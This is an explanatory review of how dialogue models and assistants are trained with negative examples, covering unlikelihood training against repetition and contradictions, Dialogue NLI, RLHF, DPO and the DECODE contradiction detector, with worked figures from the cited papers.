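# Negative Examples in Dialogue Research and Rejected Responses in Preference Optimization

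## How dialogue models and assistants are trained, and where bad examples enter

A negative example is a response that developers train a language model not to produce. Most training instead uses text that people wrote and makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Between 2019 and 2022, some chatbot researchers added negative examples to training, including replies that contradict what the chatbot said earlier, replies that repeat themselves, and replies that people wrote badly on purpose. Around the same time, other researchers adapted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method, followed in 2023. RLHF and DPO also use bad responses, but in preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The rejected response is the one that somebody judged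 worse, but it may still be a decent answer.

### Likelihood training

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $a$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

The probabilities for the next token sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model computes each of these from the conversation so far and the reply's earlier tokens.

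Likelihood training adjusts the network so that the tokens of example text become more probable. For a context $x$ and a human reply $y$ the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

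The gradient of this loss shows how training affects text that is absent from the data. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write the update to the logits as $x^* - p$, where $x^*$ has a one at the token that came next and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the text is "I have a dog", and after "a" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "car" 0.2. The update raises the logit of "dog" in proportion to 0.5 and lowers those of "cat" and "car" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. "Cat" falls further than "car" only because the model gave it a higher probability. At the same probability, it would fall just as far if the speaker had just mentioned an allergy to cats. Unseen tokens therefore lose probability, but only indirectly, and nothing in the data separates a harmless alternative from a blunder. If the training text never contains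 the first half of a bad reply, the model also gets no practice in continuing from one.

Welleck and colleagues measured how often a likelihood-trained model repeats itself. They had the model continue passages by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and counted repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). On average, 43% of the n-grams in the model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Repetition is worst under greedy decoding, and sampling at random from the model's probabilities reduces it. But the model also repeated too much in single predictions. Its top choice for the next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next token. Welleck and colleagues blame the likelihood objective itself, mainly because repetition fell when they added an unlikelihood loss, a term of the form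 minus log(1 − p) that lowers the probability p of an unwanted token. This is good evidence that the added loss reduces repetition, but weaker evidence about the cause, since a penalty on repeats might work whatever had produced them.

### Persona chat, and what counts as a contradiction

Much of the dialogue work used PersonaChat, a collection of small talk introduced by Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 personas, short character descriptions of at least five sentences each ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."). Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly assigned persona and trying to get to know the other. They produced 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances. A model trained on this data learns to predict the next line from its own persona and the dialogue history. Zhang and colleagues hoped this would give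 chatbots a stable personality, the lack of which they attributed to training on a mix of dialogue from many different speakers.

PersonaChat became the basis of ConvAI2, a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that the team from Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, scored best on every automatic measure, with a perplexity of 16.28 against 29.8 for the better of two baselines. Human judges who chatted with the finalists' systems ranked Hugging Face second. The organisers concluded that perplexity and other single-word measures miss what people notice over several turns, such as repetition, inconsistency, and whether a partner asks questions as well as answering them. The measure of word overlap was even worse, since a bot that always replied "i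 am you to do and your is like" would have beaten every entrant on it.

Training a model to avoid inconsistency requires a definition of it. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) defines a contradiction as an utterance that conflicts with one of the speaker's own earlier utterances, and a persona contradiction as one that conflicts with the speaker's persona. This definition is broader than logical contradiction. It covers "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog", but also "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", because the same person is unlikely to say both. The paper's dataset, Dialogue NLI, labels pairs of sentences from PersonaChat as entailing, neutral or contradicting. Because the labels apply only to pairs, they miss any contradiction that takes three sentences to see.

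Such labels made it possible to test whether likelihood training had taught models to avoid contradictions. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) had a chatbot score sentences from Dialogue NLI. Its perplexity on ConvAI2 was 11.4, in line with the best systems of the time. Contradicting sentences had an average perplexity of 12.5, which is close to that figure, and a chatbot that scores contradictions like ordinary replies will produce them. Neutral sentences had a much higher average perplexity of 36.7. Li and colleagues think that shared words explain much of this gap, since a contradiction usually reuses the words of the sentence it contradicts. A neutral sentence also tends to change the subject, which would make it harder to predict even for a model that understood the conversation perfectly.

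Retrieval-based dialogue models, which select an existing reply instead of composing one, had long used wrong answers in training. They learned to distinguish the true reply from others drawn at random. But a random reply is wrong only because it belongs to another conversation, so it provides little information about the errors of a model that writes its own replies.

### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of RLHF for assistants. The researchers used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, into InstructGPT. Their labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

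Supervised fine-tuning comes first and uses no bad examples. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the model learned from them by ordinary likelihood training on about 13,000 prompts.

The next step fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. For some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues broke each ranking into all its pairs, so that four outputs gave six pairs and nine gave 36. To connect scores with choices they relied on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

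$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

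This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves it unchanged, so the comparisons do not determine which score counts as acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, and they chose it so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average. Whether a response is chosen or rejected also depends on what it is compared with. In a ranking of four, the second-best response is rejected in one pair and chosen in two. The labels are also noisy, since two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

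Reinforcement learning is the last step, and from here on the language model goes by the name of policy. It receives one of 31,000 prompts for which there are no human labels, writes a response, and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes responses more probable if they scored above what it had expected for that prompt, and less probable if they scored below. The quantity to maximise is

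$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the policy pays for responses that it now produces much more often than the reference model would, and $\beta$ sets the price. Without it the policy could drift towards odd text to which the reward model gives high scores by mistake. For a response that has become rarer than it was under the reference model the term changes sign and turns into a small bonus, which works against suppressing it further.

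The rejected responses therefore train only the reward model, not the policy. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of low-scoring responses that the policy itself generates during training. Researchers call responses from the current policy on-policy, and those from people or other models off-policy.

### DPO: the same objective without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective just given and remove the middle step. For any reward $r$, they note, there is an exact expression for the policy that maximises reward minus KL penalty:

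$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the total is one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute, which is why the expression had been of little practical use. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

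$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

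This is the reward model's loss with a different score. A response's score is now $\beta$ times the amount by which its log-probability has risen since the start of training, so the language model serves as its own reward model and no separate one is needed. The expression in the large brackets is $\beta$ times the margin, which is how much more the log-probability of the chosen response has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected one. At the start of training, the language model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ = 0.1 and the chosen response has since gained 4 in log-probability while the rejected one has lost 6, the margin is 10 and the loss is about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had lost 2 and the rejected one 12, because the margin would still be 10.

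This is a large change for bad examples, because the rejected response is now part of the policy's own loss and training directly lowers its probability. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs instead of drawing new samples, and those pairs may come from a different model. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations that the AI company Anthropic had released, with response pairs from a model they could not identify. In their summarization test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them about 57% of the time. Their largest models had six billion parameters, which was small even then.

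### Three kinds of label

A response can be labeled bad regardless of what else the model might have said. The contradictions in Dialogue NLI have this kind of label. So do the malicious replies that He and Glass (2019) trained models to avoid in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, which they describe as the first study of negative training for dialogue response models. They also targeted replies that a model gives far too often. These fit the label less neatly, because a stock phrase may be perfectly good in any one conversation and a fault only when overused. Repetition is similar, and a program can label it by counting.

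A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also concerns a single response, but it records only how a user reacted, not why. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes an early example from dialogue research, the 2017 ConvAI challenge, in which people chatted with an unknown partner about a news article and could vote individual replies up or down. A down-vote might mean that the reply was false, rude, dull or off topic.

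A preference pair records only that one response is worse than another. If a user gives one answer a thumbs-up and another answer to the same prompt a thumbs-down, the two votes make a preference pair. The votes cannot be recovered from a pair alone, because both responses may be excellent or both may be terrible. A contradiction should have a probability near zero whatever the alternatives are, but a comparison is only a reason to rank the rejected response below the chosen one. A loss that drives the probability of every rejected response towards zero therefore treats a response that was only slightly less preferred as if it were bad.

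### Separate ancestry, with some points of contact

Researchers developed negative training for dialogue in response to visible faults in generated text. When Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss, they pointed to the ConvAI2 entries, whose generative models all overused common words and underused rare ones. They relate their method to earlier work in structured prediction, where training raises the scores of correct outputs and lowers those of incorrect ones, often the model's own mistakes. He and Glass began studying malicious replies through research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

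In their related-work section, Rafailov and colleagues instead trace DPO to reinforcement learning for language models and to general methods of learning from human preferences. These methods include dueling bandits, in which a learner tries actions in pairs and finds out only which one won, and preference-based reinforcement learning, which usually estimates a hidden scoring function from such outcomes and then optimises against it. They cite no work there on negative training for dialogue.

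Citations show that dialogue research also reached RLHF by other routes. Ouyang and colleagues list dialogue studies that used human feedback as a reward among the influences on earlier RLHF work. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL-penalized objective to two earlier papers, one of them on chatbots. In that paper, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for signs of user enjoyment such as laughter, and found that people rated it significantly higher when a KL term kept it close to its pretrained starting point. Ryan Lowe's name is also on both the ConvAI2 report and the InstructGPT paper, but that doesn't show that InstructGPT took a method from ConvAI2.

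There is less documented contact between dialogue research and preference optimization on negative examples. Rafailov and colleagues cite the unlikelihood paper for a baseline in their experiments. In their note on author contributions, they credit Archit Sharma with an initial analysis connecting DPO to unlikelihood and Rafael Rafailov with deriving the DPO objective. The published derivation uses reward models and the KL penalty, and no step depends on unlikelihood.

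## Unlikelihood training on contradictions from Dialogue NLI

Li and colleagues found that a likelihood-trained chatbot scored contradictions much like ordinary replies, so they trained one to make contradictions less probable. They took the unlikelihood loss from the earlier study of repetition and the contradictions from Dialogue NLI. The influence is easy to document because five of the six people who wrote the repetition study and three of the four who wrote Dialogue NLI also wrote *Don't Say That!*.

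### From repetition to other faults

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) published the repetition study under the final title *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. At each step $t$ of a training text they chose a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens and minimised

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is ordinary likelihood training on the true next token $x_t$. The second is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by $\alpha$. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01. The loss therefore comes mostly from unwanted tokens that the model is likely to produce.

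To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues treated every token that had already appeared in the passage as unwanted, except the true next token. This needs no human labels, but it applies the penalty only on human-written text, and the worst repetition occurs in the model's own text. They therefore added a second stage, in which the model continued a 50-token passage for another 100 tokens and the loss penalised each token that belonged to a repeated n-gram. This stage took only 1,500 updates. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of four-token runs were repeats after likelihood training, 28.3% after the first stage alone and 5.8% after both stages. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7, and crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the likelihood-trained model's in 82% of comparisons.

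Li and colleagues generalised the loss to dialogue:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \beta(c)\, \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the context, $y$ is a reply, and $\beta(c)$ is an extra weight for each unwanted token. The likelihood term uses a human reply. The unlikelihood term can use a different one. That reply, the unwanted tokens and the weights determine which fault the loss corrects.

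For three of the faults, the model first writes a reply of its own. To discourage copying, the loss penalises each token in an n-gram that already appears in the context. To discourage repetition, it penalises each token in an n-gram that already appears earlier in the reply. For overused words, every token in the reply is a candidate, and the weight is

$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_{\text{human}}(c)}$$

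where the two quantities are the token's share of recent model output and of human text. A word that makes up 2% of the model's output but only 1% of human text gets a weight of about 0.014. Such small weights help explain why Li and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ as high as 1,000.

On ConvAI2, penalising copying and repetition together cut the share of repeated n-grams within replies from .0210 to .0080, with little change in perplexity. The share in human replies is .0004. Penalising common words with $\alpha$ at 1,000 cut the most frequent words from 49% of the model's output to 40%, which matches human use, but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

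### Where the contradiction labels come from

Finding contradictions requires some knowledge of meaning, which Welleck and colleagues supplied for Dialogue NLI through human annotation and rules. Crowdworkers summarised each of 10,832 persona sentences as a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to an utterance by a speaker with that persona if the utterance mentioned the same object or used words very similar to those in the persona sentence.

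Dialogue NLI labels pairs of sentences by applying rules to their triples. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailing each other. A sentence about liking an activity contradicts one about disliking it. For facts such as a profession or a favourite colour, any two different values count as a contradiction. Other contradictions were made by replacing one number with another, so that "3 sisters" might become "four sisters". Of the 310,110 training pairs, 110,110 are contradictions, and about 71% of these come from the rule about different values.

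The rules make mistakes, such as treating two jobs as a contradiction when a person can have both. Welleck and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each of the 16,500 test pairs, and kept the 12,376 (75%) on which at least two agreed with the rule. Of the 5,700 contradictions, they kept 4,041 (71%). They did not check the training pairs this way. If those are as noisy as the test pairs, nearly three in ten of the replies that Li and colleagues trained their chatbot to avoid were not clear contradictions. Li and colleagues' test set had 5,500 contradictions, more than the 4,041 in the checked set, so it must include doubtful ones too.

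Welleck and colleagues first used Dialogue NLI for re-ranking. They trained a classifier on it and ran it on the candidate replies of a retrieval-based chatbot. If the classifier classified a candidate as contradicting the persona, the candidate lost points in proportion to the classifier's confidence. After a statistical correction for differences between judges, people who chatted with the system marked 16% of its utterances as contradictions, compared with 25% without re-ranking. The dialogue model stayed the same, so the classifier had to run on the candidates at every turn. Li and colleagues instead used the labels to train a model that writes its own replies.

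### Contradictions as negative examples

To turn Dialogue NLI into training data, Li and colleagues treated the first sentence of each pair as the context and the second as the reply. Entailing and neutral pairs went into a positive set of about 310,000 examples, and contradicting pairs into a negative set of about 110,000. The model learned from the positive set by likelihood training. For the negative set, the loss penalised every token of the contradicting reply $y^-$:

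$$-\sum_t \log\big(1 - p(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

In one of the paper's examples, a speaker enjoys watching baseball and basketball but adds, "I do not like running though." The contradicting reply is "I love running." The loss has one term for each word, given the words before it. Only "love" causes the contradiction, but the same formula applies to all three words, and "I" may receive the largest penalty. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 and "love" a probability of 0.05, "I" adds 0.92 to the loss and "love" adds 0.05.

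Positive examples can correct for this. "I despise running" also starts with "I", so likelihood training on such replies raises the probability of "I", which the negative examples lower. The two effects no longer cancel at the second word, where the good and bad replies differ. This works only if the positive set contains enough replies that resemble the contradictions, as those from entailing pairs in Dialogue NLI often do.

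In this example, unlikelihood training had the intended effect. The likelihood-trained model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 after the speaker had said that they did not like running and 26.2 after they had said that they did, so the word "not" made almost no difference. With unlikelihood training, the perplexities were 226.9 and 3.1. The model had not simply learned to avoid the sentence, since it gave it a high probability where it fitted. "I despise running" showed the reverse pattern, with a perplexity of 9.4 after the speaker had said that they did not like running and 247.1 after they had said that they did. Perplexity is an average per token, so differences in the probability of a whole reply are much larger. If "I love running." counts as four tokens, including the full stop, the increase from 25.5 to 226.9 makes the sentence about 6,000 times less probable.

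### Results on single sentences and full dialogues

In a broader test, Li and colleagues paired a positive reply with a contradicting one and counted the reply with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. The context was a single sentence in the two-utterance version, and a PersonaChat persona and conversation in the full-dialogue version. In the table, a "restating" reply is one that expresses a fact from the context but comes from a different conversation.

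| Measure | Two utterances: likelihood only | Two utterances: with unlikelihood | Full dialogue: likelihood only | Full dialogue: with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Perplexity of restating replies | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
| Neutral reply preferred to contradiction | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |
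| Restating reply preferred to contradiction | 41% | 85% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity on ConvAI2 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |

In the two-utterance test, the average perplexity of contradictions rose twentyfold, to 248.9, and the model ranked the neutral reply above the contradiction in 78% of cases instead of 18%. Perplexity on ordinary conversation from ConvAI2 rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9. The average for contradictions makes the improvement look more complete than it was, because a few extremely improbable sentences can pull it up. The model still ranked the contradiction above the neutral reply in 22% of cases.

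In another of the paper's examples, the contradiction stays fairly probable even after unlikelihood training. The speaker says that working in real estate for 12 years took up a lot of time, and the contradicting reply repeats the sentence almost word for word but changes "12" to "fifteen". The reply's perplexity was 3.1 under the likelihood-trained model, and unlikelihood training raised this only to 17.6.

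With full dialogues, the perplexity of contradictions less than doubled. A longer context probably makes the task harder, since the model has to find the one relevant line among the persona and the earlier turns. The labels are also less direct, because Li and colleagues matched a Dialogue NLI sentence to a conversation through its triple, so the contradicted line might not be the sentence from the original pair. Even so, the preference for neutral replies nearly doubled, which is hard to attribute to the artificial simplicity of the two-utterance test.

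### How much the negative examples contributed

The likelihood-trained model in these comparisons was trained only on Reddit and ConvAI2, while the model with unlikelihood training was also trained on the 310,000 positive pairs from Dialogue NLI. The second model therefore had two advantages: training on good replies of the kind in the test and a penalty on bad ones. The comparison does not separate their effects. A third model, trained on the same positive pairs with $\alpha$ set to zero, would have separated them, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

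The perplexities give some indirect evidence about what produced the gain. If training on good replies had produced it, those replies should have become more probable. In the two-utterance test they became less probable, even though the model had trained on such replies directly. The whole improvement came from a much larger fall in the probability of contradictions, which suggests that the negative examples were responsible. In the full-dialogue test the good replies did become more probable, so the positive examples may have contributed to the gain there.

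A more serious limitation is that the contradiction test used sentences that Li and colleagues supplied, so it did not measure how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own replies. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, which introduced DECODE, a dataset of dialogues whose last line a person wrote to contradict an earlier one. They called the unlikelihood experiment preliminary because it reported perplexity without examining generated replies or contradiction rates. Jason Weston is an author of both papers.

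The objection is a good one, because there are countless ways to contradict a statement, and a low probability for the contradictions in a test set does not guarantee a low probability for the rest. Li and colleagues asked people to judge text generated by the models trained against repetition and overused words, but not by the one trained against contradictions. It is also harder for others to run that evaluation, because the 13 released models listed on the project page include nine for copying and repetition and four for vocabulary, but none for contradictions.

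### Effects on generated replies

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* by examining replies that a chatbot generated and including a model trained with $\alpha$ = 0. The chatbot was the three-billion-parameter version of Facebook's Blender. They generated ten candidate replies to each question using beam search, a decoding method that extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable.

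Sato and colleagues designed the questions to elicit contradictions from the model. In one, the model has supposedly just said it is in North Carolina, and its partner asks, "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A consistent reply must amount to "no". Other questions called for a "yes". They built about 2,000 questions of each kind from MultiNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as Dialogue NLI. A classifier then sorted the replies into yes and no. In a hand-labelled sample, it was correct on 92% of the replies it could classify.

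They report how many lists contained at least one consistent reply and what share of the replies in those lists was consistent. The last column here shows the product of the two, which is the share of consistent replies among all candidates. In each cell, the first figure is for questions that call for a "yes" and the second for those that call for a "no".

| Training of Blender | Lists with at least one consistent reply | Consistent replies among all candidates |
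|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86% / 77% | 71% / 57% |
| Likelihood only ($\alpha$ = 0) | 100% / 99.6% | 41% / 76% |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha$ = 1 | 94% / 90% | 87% / 84% |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha$ = 10 | 91% / 94% | 88% / 91% |

The second row provides the control that the original comparison lacked. The model trained with likelihood on correct answers tended to say "no", even when the right answer was "yes". Adding the penalty on wrong answers raised the share of consistent candidates from 41% to 87% on one kind of question and from 76% to 84% on the other. Both models trained on the same correct answers, so this is much better evidence than the original comparison that negative examples have an effect of their own.

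But the penalty also made each list more uniform. The likelihood-only model nearly always produced at least one consistent reply among its ten candidates, while with unlikelihood training between 6% and 10% of the lists contained none. Which model is better therefore depends on how the reply is chosen from the list. A chatbot that sends its top candidate without further checks should benefit from unlikelihood training. If a perfect contradiction detector chose the reply, the likelihood-only model would do better on this test, because its lists nearly always include a consistent candidate. Real detectors make mistakes, though, and these are less likely to result in a contradictory reply when most candidates are consistent.

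The experiment is also close to a best case for the method. Sato and colleagues trained on questions of the same form as those in the test, though they built them from different sentence pairs. The good and bad answers differed in their first word, "yes" or "no", so the penalty applied from the start to the word that made an answer contradictory. In a contradiction such as "I love running", the first token is harmless. The classifier also tended to accept replies that began with the right word but contradicted the earlier statement later on. For example, one model generated a statement that buying a house was the last thing it wanted to do. Its later reply denied being desperate to buy one but added that it just wanted to buy a house, and the classifier counted that reply as consistent.

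*BoB* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence from less restricted conversation, and cites Li and colleagues as the first to use unlikelihood training against contradictions in dialogue. One component of the system drafts a reply, and another revises it to fit the persona. Song and colleagues trained the second component on MultiNLI, using likelihood for entailing sentences and unlikelihood for contradicting ones. Judges rated 100 replies per model, giving 1 for a reply that fitted the persona, 0 for one unrelated to it and −1 for a contradiction. The full system averaged 0.60, and a version without the unlikelihood objective averaged 0.48.

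This does show an improvement in replies that the model wrote itself, but the cause is less clear. The removed objective also contains the likelihood term for entailing sentences, so the ablation may have removed good examples along with bad ones. Ratings for fluency and informativeness rose too, and Song and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to the additional sentence data. The average rating is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when the chatbot contradicts its persona less or when it mentions the persona more often in replies that would otherwise have been unrelated to it.

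### Training without pairs

Li and colleagues point out that the positive and negative examples do not have to share a context. If a developer sees a chatbot contradict itself, the conversation and the bad reply can serve as a negative example without anyone writing a better reply. DPO cannot use such an example alone, because its loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

The drawback of this freedom is that the unlikelihood loss does not measure whether a good reply has become more probable than a bad one in the same context, because each of its terms depends on a single reply. This matters in the two-utterance results, where restating replies became less probable along with the contradictions, though by much less. Sato and colleagues gave each context both a correct and an incorrect answer, which could have served as a preference pair, but the loss still treated the two answers separately.

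Li and colleagues compared replies in pairs only when they tested the model. They counted how often a good reply had a lower perplexity than a contradiction. This measure resembles a model's accuracy on preference pairs, although the Dialogue NLI labels do not depend on comparing the two replies.

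## DECODE: contradictions written by people, used to train a detector

To measure contradictions in chatbot replies, Nie and colleagues built a detector, a classifier that estimates whether a reply contradicts what its speaker said before. Dialogue NLI covers only personal facts, so they collected a more varied training dataset, DECODE.

### How people wrote the contradictions

Crowdworkers received part of a conversation between two people and added one or two lines, so that the last line contradicted something its speaker had said earlier. They also marked the earlier lines involved in the contradiction. The conversations came from ConvAI2 and three other collections, which include discussions of Wikipedia topics and of emotional experiences. Nie and colleagues used conversations between people so that the examples would not reflect the faults of particular chatbots.

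The workers could write any kind of contradiction. In one dialogue, a speaker hopes the other person will stay in touch with old friends, but later advises, "You should forget about them and go on with your life." The rules behind Dialogue NLI, which compare facts such as jobs and pets, would not produce this example.

Each worker had to pass a short test and could write at most 20 examples. Together they wrote 17,713 contradicting dialogues. Three other workers checked part of the collection, and only the 4,121 dialogues that all three judged contradictory went into the validation and test sets. All three saw a contradiction in about 65% of the dialogues they checked, and at most one did in about 16%. The training examples did not have to pass this check, so some are probably doubtful. Nie and colleagues then added an equal number of ordinary dialogues of similar length from the same sources,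 which gave 27,184 dialogues for training and 4,216 for testing.

To find out whether a detector trained on human writing would work on chatbots, the researchers also had people talk to a range of chatbots, including some trained with unlikelihood, and mark any reply that contradicted an earlier one. Some participants had instructions to provoke contradictions. The resulting test set has 764 dialogues, half of which end with a contradiction by the chatbot. Three more annotators verified every label.

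### Comparing pairs of lines or whole dialogues

Nie and colleagues compared two designs, both built on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model often used for classification. The whole-dialogue detector joins all the earlier lines into one text and takes this text and the last line as its input. The utterance-pair detector compares the last line, $u_n$, with each of the same speaker's earlier lines separately and keeps the highest result:

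$$\hat{y} = \max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Here $S$ is the set of the speaker's earlier lines and $f$ is the estimated probability that two lines contradict each other. If three earlier lines give 0.02, 0.91 and 0.05, the dialogue's score is 0.91. The detector flags anything above 0.5, and the pair with the highest score shows which line the reply contradicts. But this design leaves out the other speaker's words. If someone answers "No" to a question about having children and later mentions a son, the two lines contradict each other only when read with the question.

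The table gives the accuracy of both designs after training on DECODE.

| Test dialogues | Utterance-pair detector | Whole-dialogue detector |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 93.19% | 96.85% |
| Between a person and a chatbot | 84.69% | 70.03% |
| Written contradictions, with two unrelated lines inserted | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| Written contradictions, with the contradicted lines removed | 78.4% | 34.4% |

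The whole-dialogue detector did better on dialogues like those in its training data, but much worse on conversations with chatbots. The last row helps explain why. In that test, the contradicted lines were removed, so the correct answer is always "no contradiction". The whole-dialogue detector gave this answer only 34.4% of the time, worse than guessing, so it must have relied on something other than a conflict between lines.

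Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole-dialogue detector had learned superficial patterns in the written contradictions. The dataset makes this easy because the contradicting lines came from people trying to contradict themselves, while the other dialogues were ordinary conversation. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising lines that sound deliberately contrary. The utterance-pair detector also lost about 15 points when the contradicted lines were missing, so it had the same problem to some degree. Removing the other speaker's lines from the whole-dialogue detector's input did not help much, so ignoring that speaker does not fully explain the utterance-pair detector's advantage.

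The training data also mattered. An utterance-pair detector trained on Dialogue NLI reached only 76.54% accuracy on the written dialogues and 75.26% on the chatbot dialogues. Training on DECODE together with Dialogue NLI and three other collections of labelled sentence pairs gave 83.64% on the chatbot dialogues, slightly below the result for DECODE alone.

### Why most alarms were false

In the test with chatbots, half the dialogues ended in a contradiction. Contradictions are much rarer in the full logs of those conversations, where Nie and colleagues counted 381 among 8,933 utterances, or about 4%. The utterance-pair detector found 74.28% of them, but only 23.94% of its alarms were correct (its precision). It raised roughly 280 correct alarms and 900 false ones.

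A detector's precision normally drops when contradictions are rare. Suppose a detector flags 75% of contradictions and 10% of other replies. If half of all replies are contradictions, 88% of the replies it flags are contradictions. If only 4% of all replies are, that figure falls to 24%. Comparing each reply with many earlier lines lowers precision further. If each harmless pair has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a harmless reply compared with five earlier lines has a nearly 10% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

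However, some of the false alarms may have had some basis. The detector flagged between 44% and 46% of the replies that only one or two annotators had judged contradictory. Errors on single replies also matter less when scores are averaged over many replies. When Nie and colleagues compared different chatbots, the detector's average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people found.

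### Re-ranking BlenderBot's replies

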